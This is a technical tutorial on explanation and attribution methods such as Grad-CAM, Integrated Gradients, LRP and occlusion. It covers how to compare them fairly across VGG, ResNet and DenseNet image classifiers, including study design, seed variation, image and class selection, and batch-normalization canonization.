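# Comparing explanation methods across neural network architectures: what a fair comparison of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet requires

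## Attribution maps and the three network families

Attribution methods in explainable artificial intelligence score each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output of a trained model. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixels and the output is the number the network computes for one class, such as "tiger cat". The resulting array of scores is an attribution map, which researchers usually display as a heatmap over the image. A doctor might use such a map to see which part of a scan led to a predicted diagnosis, or a developer might discover from it that a classifier depends on the background.

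Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define attribution for a network that takes an input $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ and produces one score per class. For a chosen class $c$, an attribution method returns a vector $R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N]$ with one entry per input feature. The entry is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

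An attribution map depends on the network as well as the method. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are all convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and produces one grid of numbers per filter, called a feature map or channel. A function called the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero between convolutions, and pooling layers shrink the grids. The final part of the network, the head, turns the last feature maps into class scores. The three families connect their layers differently, and some attribution methods are sensitive to these connections.

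### Six methods

In what follows, $f(x)$ stands for the score of the class under study, before the softmax step that converts scores into probabilities. The simplest method takes the slope of that score with respect to each pixel:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes slopes during training, delivers all of these in one backward pass. A large gradient means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the score a great deal. That is a measure of sensitivity, which can differ sharply from contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient ranks the second investment far above the first. Yet for someone who put 20,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 21,000 of the final capital and the second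 for 10,000. Input×Gradient recovers those two figures by multiplying each slope by the input value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Both formulas use the slope at a single point, and this can mislead when the function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and the input receives no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images, often a black picture) to the input:

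$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the input's attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations.

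Integrated Gradients attributions depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, the method assigns $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to each input. With baseline $(1,0)$, it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both results are valid because each measures the change from a different baseline, so a comparison between networks has to hold the baseline fixed.

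Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. It scores locations in the feature maps of one convolutional layer, normally the last, and the user then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute it from the feature maps $A^k$ of that layer:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

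Here $Z$ is the number of locations in a feature map. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the class score over map $k$, so a map gets more weight if increasing its values would raise the score. The outer ReLU discards locations whose weighted sum is negative, because the aim is to show evidence for the class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, each layer dividing what it receives among its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation requirement: the relevances in every layer should sum to $f(x)$. Many ways of dividing the score meet that requirement, so LRP is a family of rules. Let $a_j$ be the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ its weight into unit $k$ of the next layer,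 $b_k$ the bias of unit $k$ (a constant that the layer adds), and $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents the fraction from exploding when $z_k$ is close to zero, at the price of absorbing a little relevance. The bias absorbs some too, so conservation is approximate. The positive-only rule ignores every contribution that pulled unit $k$ down:

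$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+ + b_k^+}\, R_k$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero. Papers often label this rule α1β0, after a more general rule that weights positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$. Conventions for that general rule vary. Bach and colleagues require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, whereas *EVO-LRP* (2025) puts a minus sign before the negative part and requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$, so a reported $\beta$ means little without its formula. *EVO-LRP* also leaves the bias out of the denominators. Practitioners rarely apply one rule throughout. A common recipe assigns the epsilon rule to fully connected layers and, to convolutions, a gamma rule that gives positive contributions extra weight. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*,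 note that the gamma rule runs from the epsilon rule at $\gamma = 0$ to the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows without limit.

Occlusion needs no backward pass. The experimenter covers a patch of the image with a neutral value such as grey, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. Repeating this at every patch position gives the map. The patch size affects both the map and the number of extra runs. A 224×224 image takes 196 extra runs with non-overlapping 16×16-pixel patches and 50,176 with single-pixel patches.

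### What a method needs from the network

For a comparison across architectures, the most useful way to sort these methods is by the access they require.

Occlusion, LIME and the model-independent form of SHAP need only a network's inputs and outputs, so they run on any classifier without modification. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among features.

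The gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients require a network that software can differentiate, but they don't require knowledge of its individual layers. Backpropagation handles additions, concatenations and normalization automatically.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps and gradients at one layer, which the user chooses. LRP replaces the backward computation throughout the network, so every type of layer needs a rule. In *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) describe assigning rules to layers as the biggest challenge in implementing such methods. Their library, Zennit, assigns rules by layer type and position, and temporarily restructures a network where no rule fits.

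Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, instead sort attribution methods by mechanism into backpropagation-based, activation-based and perturbation-based methods. This puts LRP in the same group as the plain gradient. The grouping is sensible for describing how maps arise, but it hides a practical difference, because LRP can lack a valid rule for a layer that poses no difficulty for the gradient.

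### VGG, ResNet and DenseNet

The three families date from 2014 to 2017. Each includes several networks of different depths, and the 16 in a name such as VGG16 is the number of layers with trained weights. In the table, $x_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$, $H_\ell$ is the operation it performs, and square brackets denote concatenation.

| | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First described | 2014 | 2015 | 2016, conference version 2017 |
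| Output of layer $\ell$ | $H_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$ | $H_\ell(x_{\ell-1}) + x_{\ell-1}$ | $H_\ell([x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1}])$ |
| Batch normalization | None in the original; after each convolution in a later version | After each convolution | Before the ReLU and the convolution |
| Head | Three fully connected layers | Global average pooling, one fully connected layer | Global average pooling, one fully connected layer |
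| Last convolutional maps, 224×224 input | 14×14 | 7×7 | 7×7 |

VGG, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), stacks 3×3 convolutions, interrupted by five max-pooling layers, and ends with fully connected layers of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. Every layer has exactly one predecessor, which makes VGG the easiest of the three families for LRP. The fully connected head has a separate weight for each location in the last feature maps, but Grad-CAM's averaging step discards the differences between locations. The head also rules out Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), which requires global average pooling directly before the classifier. VGG's preprocessing subtracts the mean colour of the training images, so an input of all zeros represents an average-coloured picture, not a black one. This matters for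 methods that need a baseline or filler value, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

The original VGG has no batch normalization, a layer that rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts after training. Software libraries also distribute a version with it. PyTorch's collection of vision models, for example, includes both VGG16 and vgg16_bn, so "VGG16" in a paper may refer to either. Batch normalization matters mainly for LRP and similar rule-based methods, because it places two linear steps in a row where most rules assume one. Users can remove it by canonization, which rewrites the network without changing its outputs.

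ResNet, introduced by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, adds skip connections. A block of two or three convolutions computes a correction $F(x)$, the skip connection adds the block's input to give $F(x) + x$, and another ReLU follows the addition. Where the number of channels changes, a 1×1 convolution on the skip path can match the dimensions. With this design, they trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and explored models with over 1,000 layers on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. The addition matters for an attribution method only if the method handles layers one by one. LRP, for example, needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two paths, and Anders and colleagues have to split ResNet's modules before they can attach such a rule.

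ResNet's head is also simpler. Global average pooling reduces each final feature map to one number, and a single layer weights those numbers. Every location in a map therefore has the same influence on the class score, so averaging the gradient discards no information, and Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM up to a constant factor. Because of the coarser final grid, the Grad-CAM map for a ResNet has 49 cells, compared with 196 for a VGG.

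DenseNet (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016, *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*) replaces ResNet's addition with concatenation. Each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block and contributes a few of its own, 32 in the standard ImageNet models. Transition layers between the blocks reduce the number of channels and halve the height and width of the feature maps. Concatenation complicates LRP because the relevance of a feature map has to be collected from every later layer that takes it as input.

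A DenseNet layer also orders its operations differently, applying normalization, then ReLU, then convolution. This again makes LRP harder to apply. In VGG and ResNet, the normalization directly follows a convolution and merges into it easily. In DenseNet, a ReLU separates the normalization from the convolution that follows, and the convolutions before it feed several layers at once, each with its own normalization.

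Concatenation also makes the target layer for Grad-CAM ambiguous. In DenseNet-121, the last convolution produces 32 feature maps, but the classifier uses 1,024, most of which come from earlier layers. "The last convolutional layer" is clear for VGG, but for DenseNet-121 it could mean either set. The full concatenated set is the better choice because the 32 maps omit most of what the classifier receives.

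### How far these networks are still in use

The three families are no longer the newest image classifiers, but they remain common in applied work. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) classifies 213 studies by architecture. ResNet variants account for 29, VGG variants for nine and DenseNet for four, together about a fifth. The largest group, with 41 studies, is U-Net networks, which outline regions in a scan, so the three families probably make up more than a fifth of the pure classifiers. Transformers, a newer type of network built on attention instead of convolution, account for 20 and are the fastest-growing category. A 2026 review of 18 studies, *Convolutional neural networks for medical imaging in resource-constrained settings*, also lists ResNet, DenseNet and VGG among the commonly used architectures.

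Researchers choose these networks partly for practical reasons. *Application of deep learning methods in the classification of normal and pneumonia lung images*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, gives three reasons for using VGG16, ResNet50 and two other networks: their designs differ, earlier pneumonia research used them often, and the study's dataset was small, which favoured mature pretrained weights over a new architecture. The second reason tends to perpetuate itself, because each study that chooses a network for its frequent use adds to that use.

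Research on explanation methods relies on the same networks. Rao and colleagues ran their main experiments on VGG19 and ResNet152. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) uses ResNet-50 for its main analyses and repeats them on a three-dimensional DenseNet-121. *Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) applies nine explanation methods to networks including ResNet50 and DenseNet. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) uses VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t, a more recent convolutional design, and excludes transformers on the grounds that they often require specialized methods. A comparison limited to VGG, ResNet and DenseNet is therefore relevant to much current practice, though its results may not extend to transformers.

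### Faithfulness and implementation invariance

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map reflects what the network used. A faithful map may look wrong to a person. If a classifier identifies a butterfly partly from the leaf beneath it, a faithful map highlights the leaf, even though an annotator would draw the box around the butterfly. Nobody has a list of the pixels a trained network used, so researchers rely on indirect measures such as deletion scores, which track how the output changes as regions are removed in the order the map ranks them. Sundararajan and colleagues found such tests hard to interpret, because an odd result may come from the altered images, the model or the attribution method, and they turned to formal requirements instead.

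One of those requirements is implementation invariance, which means that an attribution method always produces identical maps for functionally equivalent networks. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, even if they are built differently. Occlusion is implementation invariant because it uses only the network's outputs. Gradient methods are too, because a function's gradient does not depend on how the function is computed.

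A layer-wise rule can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. For example, the function $y = 2x_1 - x_2$ equals 3 at the input $(2, 1)$. If a network computes it in a single layer, the positive-only rule gives all 3 units of relevance to $x_1$. Another network first computes $h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 = 5$ and $h_2 = 2x_2 = 2$, and then subtracts $h_2$ from $h_1$. Here the rule gives all 3 units to $h_1$ and then divides them in the ratio 4 to 1, so $x_1$ receives 2.4 and $x_2$ receives 0.6, even though $x_2$ lowers the output. Input×Gradient returns 4 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ in both networks.

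Published accounts disagree about whether LRP satisfies implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that it does not, and Pahde and colleagues say the same of rule-based methods in general. Sarpong and Commey mark it as invariant under standard rules, but add that this holds only for particular architecture families. The disagreement comes partly from treating LRP as one method. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule equals Input×Gradient in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so there it inherits the gradient's invariance, provided that $\varepsilon$ is negligible and the denominator includes the bias. The positive-only rule is not guaranteed to be invariant, as the example shows, and neither are the mixed recipes that practitioners recommend. For work across VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, it is safer to assume that LRP maps depend on how the network is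 built. Grad-CAM maps can too, since equivalent networks may have different feature maps at the chosen layer.

The implementation invariance axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function. A trained VGG16 and a trained ResNet-50 compute different functions even when they assign the same label to every test image, because their scores differ and respond differently to changes in the input. An invariant method may therefore produce different maps for the two networks without being flawed.

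## Deciding what the comparison should show, and choosing networks and images

Because two trained networks compute different functions, a gap between their attribution scores can come from the explanation method, the network, or how well the method suits the network. The design of a study determines which of these causes a researcher can tell apart, so the researcher has to decide what to claim before choosing networks.

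### Three claims and the evidence for each

The narrowest claim is that method A beats method B on one network with one set of trained weights. This claim is enough for a hospital that has already chosen its classifier. To test the claim, the researcher scores both methods on the same set of images and calculates the difference in scores for each image. Adding images makes the average difference more precise.

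The claim that explanation method A beats method B on networks in general treats the tested networks as a sample. Adding images does not enlarge that sample, because ten thousand images run through one ResNet-50 still test only one network. The researcher needs many networks, and VGG, ResNet and DenseNet make a small sample. If A and B were equally likely to win on any family, one of them would win on all three a quarter of the time. If A wins on all three, it is therefore safer to say that A won on the three networks tested.

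To claim that network X is easier to explain than network Y, a study must apply the same method to both networks and use a score that means the same thing on both, which many deletion scores do not. It must also repeat the comparison with other methods, because a gap under Grad-CAM alone may show only that Grad-CAM suits X. If the claim is about architectures rather than two particular sets of weights, the study also needs several trained networks of each architecture.

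Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, make both broader claims from one set of results. They ran nine explanation methods on 12 ImageNet networks. Ten were five architectures in two versions each, one trained normally and one trained on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training). The other two were ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of normal and altered images. The researchers recommend Grad-CAM for any convolutional network and ResNet-50 as the architecture, based on averages over the first ten networks.

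The recommendation of ResNet-50 is based on two trained networks per architecture, and its lead is small enough that a new training run could reverse the order. ResNet-50 ranks first on only one of the study's four metrics. It leads overall because its average rank across the four is 2.25, against 2.75 for both DenseNet-161 and GoogLeNet. In the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotated box around the object, the median is 86.58% for DenseNet-161, 86.40% for ResNet-50 and 86.13% for GoogLeNet. These differences are much smaller than the spread within each architecture, where the middle half of the scores spans 10 to 18 points.

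### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher runs every method on every network with the same images. The result is a table with one score per pair, and each score splits into four parts:

$$S_{mn} = \mu + M_m + N_n + I_{mn}$$

Here $S_{mn}$ is the score of method $m$ on network $n$, and $\mu$ is the mean of the whole table. The method effect $M_m$ is the method's average over all networks, minus $\mu$. The model effect $N_n$ is the network's average over all methods, minus $\mu$. The interaction $I_{mn}$ is what remains of the pair's score after subtracting $\mu$, $M_m$ and $N_n$.

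An invented example shows why the interaction matters:

| | Method A | Method B | Average | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| DenseNet | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Method effect | 0 | 0 | | |

For A on VGG, the interaction is $0.40 - 0.30 - 0 - 0.05 = +0.05$. It is also +0.05 for B on DenseNet, and −0.05 for the other two pairs. Looking only at the bottom rows would suggest a tie, although A beats B by 0.10 on VGG and loses by 0.10 on DenseNet. The model effect is also misleading. VGG averages 0.10 more than DenseNet, but the whole difference comes from A, since B scores 0.30 on both.

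Pooling results over networks can therefore hide a reversal in the rankings. Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested 17 methods with 20 metrics, using three architectures and three datasets for each type of input. For their main ranking, they took the median score for each combination of network and dataset, averaged the medians and ranked the methods. This makes the ranking less sensitive to any one network, but it would produce a tie in the example above. They also examined the rankings for each architecture separately, which is the way to find a reversal.

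An interaction can occur without a reversal. Suppose that methods A and B score 0.40 and 0.20 on one network and 0.20 and 0.10 on another. The gap between the methods shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10, so the formula gives a nonzero interaction, although A scores twice as high as B on both networks. If the second network simply produces smaller scores, doubling them removes both the interaction and the model effect. Rescaling cannot remove a reversal, because multiplying all of one network's scores by a positive constant does not change which method scores higher on it. When the scale of a score may differ between networks, the order of the methods within each network is therefore stronger evidence than the size of the gap between them.

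Missing scores can make averages misleading. CAM cannot run on AlexNet or MobileNet, so Nourelahi and colleagues have CAM scores for only six of the ten networks. On a localization test, which counts how often a box drawn from the map matches the annotated box, CAM averages 67.63% over those six, while Grad-CAM averages 62.29% over all ten. CAM's apparent lead comes from the four networks it is missing, mainly the two AlexNets, where Grad-CAM scores about 35%. Over the same six networks, Grad-CAM averages 68.59%, slightly higher than CAM.

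A full table also helps expose errors. CAM and Grad-CAM are equivalent on a ResNet, so their pointing-game scores should agree. They do on the normally trained ResNet-50, at 92.00% and 91.95%, but on one of the two ResNet-50s trained on mixed images, CAM scores 91.10% and Grad-CAM 58.80%. This gap is more likely to come from an error in how that pair was run than from a real interaction.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same method on different networks. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the settings of the perturbation methods for each network. For LIME, they used 50 image segments on the normal ResNet-50 and 20 on the adversarially trained one. Klein and colleagues use different LRP rules for convolutional networks and transformers. Both choices are defensible, but "LIME" or "LRP" in the results then refers to a procedure for choosing settings, and the comparison is fair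 only if the researcher chooses settings for the other methods with similar care.

### What differs between pretrained networks

Most comparisons use networks that someone else trained. The difference between a downloaded VGG16 and a downloaded DenseNet-121 includes the architecture and much else.

The easiest difference to see between these networks is accuracy. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists PyTorch's VGG-16 at 71.59% on ImageNet and its ResNet-50 at 76.12%. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*, DenseNet-121 reaches 74.43% with about 8 million trained weights, whereas VGG-16 has about 138 million. A more accurate network may also use different evidence, so a gap in attribution scores could result from the difference in accuracy rather than from how the layers are connected.

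Training recipes also differ, even between weights for the same architecture. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.130% for the older set and 80.858% for the newer one. That difference is nearly three times the gap between the older set and DenseNet-121, whose weights PyTorch ported from LuaTorch, an older framework. A paper should therefore name the exact weight file. It should also state the preprocessing, because PyTorch attaches a preprocessing step to each set of weights, so two networks can receive different crops of the same photograph.

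Training can affect scores much more than architecture does, as the results of Nourelahi and colleagues show. With the plain gradient, the normally trained ResNet-50 scored 64.50% in the pointing game and the normally trained DenseNet-161 scored 66.15%, a difference of less than 2 points. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's score to 86.15%, a gain of more than 21 points. With Grad-CAM, however, the ResNet-50 scored 91.95% both before and after. Adversarial training is a drastic change that also cut the network's accuracy from 76.15% to 56.25%, so ordinary differences in training recipe probably matter less. Still, a study with one recipe per architecture cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of architecture.

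### Pairs that differ in one respect

VGG and DenseNet differ in their connections, depth, width, normalization and head, so any of these could be responsible if their scores differ. Comparing two networks that differ in only one respect leaves fewer possible causes.

Rao and colleagues used such a pair to investigate why blurring Input×Gradient maps greatly improved their scores on VGG19 but not on ResNet18. The test tiles four images into a grid and measures how much of the positive attribution for a class falls on the image of that class. Blurring also brought no systematic improvement on a VGG19 with batch normalization, which has no skip connections. This suggests that the cause is normalization rather than skip connections. They propose that normalization centres each layer's inputs around zero, which scrambles the signs of individual contributions, so that those of nearby pixels no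 longer add up to a meaningful local total.

Hesse and colleagues apply the same approach more widely. They compare ResNets of 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, a standard ResNet-50 with a wider one, and networks with and without batch normalization and bias terms. They then repeat most of these comparisons on VGG. An effect that appears in both families is less likely to depend on some other feature of ResNet. Their ResNet-50 without batch normalization reaches 75.81% accuracy, against 76.12% for the standard one, so accuracy is unlikely to explain a difference between them. The two may still differ in initialization, because deep ResNets without normalization usually need a special one to train well.

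Some networks in the same family differ in more than depth. ResNet-18 uses blocks of two convolutions, while ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 use blocks of three, so those three give a cleaner comparison of depth. DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 add 32 feature maps per layer, but DenseNet-161 adds 48, so moving from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 increases width as well as depth. Even without DenseNet-161, the number of feature maps entering the classifier grows with depth, from 1,024 in DenseNet-121 to 1,664 in DenseNet-169 and 1,920 in DenseNet-201.

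Comparing VGG16 directly with DenseNet-121 is still reasonable for someone choosing between those two downloadable models. In that case the total difference matters, and the claim should be about those two trained models.

### Several seeds per architecture

Networks trained with the same architecture, data and recipe still differ when their random seeds differ, because the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps can therefore vary between seeds. Its measures, which correlate how the maps of different models score image regions, stayed largely stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3. A summary score may be steadier than the individual maps, but researchers have to check this for each score.

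Suppose three VGG runs score 0.38, 0.33 and 0.37 and three ResNet runs score 0.31, 0.36 and 0.35. VGG leads by 0.02 on average. A study with one run of each could have found anything from a VGG lead of 0.07 to a ResNet lead of 0.03, and thousands of images would have made either result look precise.

Counting gives a rough minimum for the number of runs. Eight scores can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and in only two of these is every score in one group higher than every score in the other. Complete separation would therefore occur by chance about 3% of the time with four runs per architecture, and 10% of the time with three.

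Hesse and colleagues report almost identical results for five seeds of ResNet-50, with rank correlations of at least 0.996 between the method rankings. However, all five networks started from the same pretrained weights, and the seeds affected only 30 further rounds of training. The check therefore shows that this later stage adds little noise, but not how much five ResNet-50s trained from scratch would differ. Varying the fine-tuning seed is still informative for an applied study that fine-tunes one set of downloaded weights, but the results support a claim about those starting weights, not about the architecture.

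A difference between two architectures means little until the researcher knows how much two runs of one architecture differ. For *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of ResNet-18, generally changing one factor at a time, such as the architecture, optimizer, initialization, data order or hardware randomness. They then measured how consistently each variant and the original misclassified the same images, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. Agreement was around 0.7 throughout, and changing the architecture reduced it no more than switching on hardware randomness. Networks that assign the same labels may still have different attribution maps, so this result does not settle whether the same holds for explanations.

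### Choosing the images

Researchers often restrict a test to images that the network classifies well, because an explanation map is hard to judge when the prediction is uncertain. Rao and colleagues select images separately for each network, keeping those it classifies with at least 0.99 confidence. One reason for the high threshold is that their grid test assumes each image contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. This selection is harmless when comparing two methods on one network, since both receive the same images.

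Selecting images with a confidence threshold of 0.99 is a problem when comparing networks, because VGG19 and ResNet152 each get their own test set. Some networks also reach that threshold less often than others. On images that both versions of ResNet-50 label correctly, Nourelahi and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.89 for the normal network and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. The threshold would keep many images for the normal network and far fewer, probably easier, ones for the adversarially trained network. Hesse and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier study that used only the 250 images its models classified most confidently and correctly, since such images may not represent the rest.

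Using only images that every network classifies correctly gives all of them the same test set, but biases it towards easy images. Meding and colleagues found that all 13 of their ResNet-18 variants were right on 48.2% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and all were wrong on 14.3%. With their average accuracy of 69% and independent errors, all 13 would have been right on less than 1%. The shared set is large, about 24,000 images, but these images hardly separate the networks. In a second group of 11 very different models, including transformers, at least ten were right on 46.0% of the images and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. When the researchers removed both the easy and the impossible images, agreement between many pairs of models fell close to chance.

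The shared set also depends on which networks are compared. It cannot contain more images than the weakest network classifies correctly, so adding one poor network changes which images are used to test all the others.

The choice of images can change how explanation methods rank. Nourelahi and colleagues tested explanation methods on 2,000 random images and again on images that both versions of an architecture label correctly. On the correctly labelled images, Grad-CAM tied for first with RISE, which scores regions by covering random parts of the image. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the areas that most affect the class score, came third. On the random images, Extremal Perturbation came first, RISE second and Grad-CAM third. The correctly labelled images are common to the two versions of one architecture but not to all five architectures, so they are better suited to comparing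 training methods than to comparing architectures.

The best default for comparing VGG, ResNet and DenseNet is to test every network on the same random sample of images, filtered only by image properties. Nourelahi and colleagues, for example, exclude photographs with several annotated objects or with one that fills more than half the frame. These filters limit the kinds of images the results apply to, but they do not depend on any network's predictions. The researcher can report results separately for images that all networks classify correctly, images on which they disagree and images that all misclassify. If a method outperforms the others only in the first group, its advantage is limited to easy images.

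### Choosing the class to explain

The researcher has to say which class's score the maps explain. The usual choices are the true class, taken from the image's label, and the predicted class, the one with the highest score. These are the same when the network classifies the image correctly.

A comparison between networks should explain the same class for every network on a given image, normally the true class. If VGG labels a photograph "tabby" and ResNet labels it "tiger cat", explaining each network's own prediction produces maps for different classes, and a difference between those maps reveals little about either the method or the architecture. Hesse and colleagues explain the true class across the whole ImageNet validation set, including images that a network gets wrong. Some maps therefore explain a class the network did not predict. Such a map can still show which regions counted for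 or against that class, but it does not explain the network's decision, so the predicted class is the right choice for auditing errors.

The researcher must also choose between the class score before the softmax step and the probability after it. Writing $f_c$ for the score of class $c$ and $p_c$ for its probability, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

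The sum runs over all classes, so the gradient of the probability measures support for class $c$ relative to the other classes. When the network is nearly certain, $p_c$ is close to 1, so the two terms in the bracket almost cancel and the gradient shrinks towards zero. The attributions of a confident network and a hesitant one would then differ in size for reasons unrelated to where the evidence lies. Hesse and colleagues found that explaining the score before the softmax gave better results for almost every method on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

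Maps computed from the score before the softmax can differ between two networks that assign identical probabilities to every image. Adding the same quantity to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity varies with the image, it changes the gradient of each score. Subtracting the average of all class scores before computing the map removes this source of difference without introducing the network's confidence into the map.

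## Rewriting a network without changing what it computes

For the same image and class, LRP maps can depend on how a network's computation is divided into layers. Canonization reduces this dependence by rewriting the network so that it contains only layers the attribution method can handle. According to Pahde and colleagues, Excitation Backprop and DeepLIFT have the same difficulty. Excitation Backprop is equivalent to LRP's positive-only rule, and DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference image. Occlusion and the gradient methods need no rewrite because they are implementation invariant.

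### One function, several maps

A convolution with two inputs, both equal to 1, and weights of 3 and −1 outputs $3 - 1 = 2$. A normalization layer then multiplies this by a scale of −1 and adds a shift of 5, which gives 3. Raising the first input from 1 to 2 would lower the result from 3 to 0, while raising the second from 1 to 2 would increase it from 3 to 4. The second input therefore supports the output and the first opposes it.

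The positive-only rule applies to convolutions but not to normalization. If relevance passes through the normalization layer unchanged, all 3 units reach the convolution. The only positive contribution there is $3 \times 1$, so the first input receives all 3 units.

Merging the two layers reverses the attribution. Multiplying the weights by −1 gives −3 and 1, and the shift becomes a bias of 5. The output is still $-3 + 1 + 5 = 3$, and the two versions agree for every other input too. But now only the second input makes a positive contribution, so the first receives no attribution.

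Other treatments of the normalization layer give yet other maps, all for the same function at the same input:

| Treatment of normalization | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Pass relevance through unchanged | 3 | 0 |
| Use the plain gradient | −3 | 0 |
| Apply the epsilon rule | −2 | 0 |
| Merge, leaving the bias out of the rule | 0 | 3 |
| Merge, counting the bias | 0 | 0.5 |

Zennit overwrites the gradient of individual layers, and according to its *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient. The ready-made LRP recipes contain no rule for normalization, so normalization layers use the plain gradient by default. In the example, the normalization layer's gradient is −1, which turns 3 units of relevance into −3. The epsilon rule instead treats normalization as a linear layer with one input, which contributes $2 \times (-1) = -2$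 to the total of 3, while the shift absorbs the other 5.

The two merged versions differ because implementations treat the bias differently. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* includes it in the denominator of the basic rule, and Zennit has a setting for ignoring it. If the bias is included, the second input receives $\tfrac{1}{1+5}$ of the 3 units and the bias absorbs the rest. This setting matters more after merging, which moves every shift into a bias.

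Studies of canonization do not all compare merging against the same unmerged version. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) compares it with bypassing the normalization layer (the first row of the table). Pahde and colleagues computed their maps with Zennit, so their unmerged maps probably correspond to the second row.

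Bypassing and merging often agree. Let $g$ be the number by which normalization multiplies a channel. If $g$ is positive and the rule ignores the bias, $g$ cancels:

$$\frac{(g\,a_j w_j)^+}{\sum_{j'} (g\,a_{j'} w_{j'})^+} = \frac{(a_j w_j)^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'})^+}$$

If $g$ is negative, positive contributions become negative, so the rule credits the opposite inputs, as in the example. Training can make $g$ negative because the scale is a free parameter.

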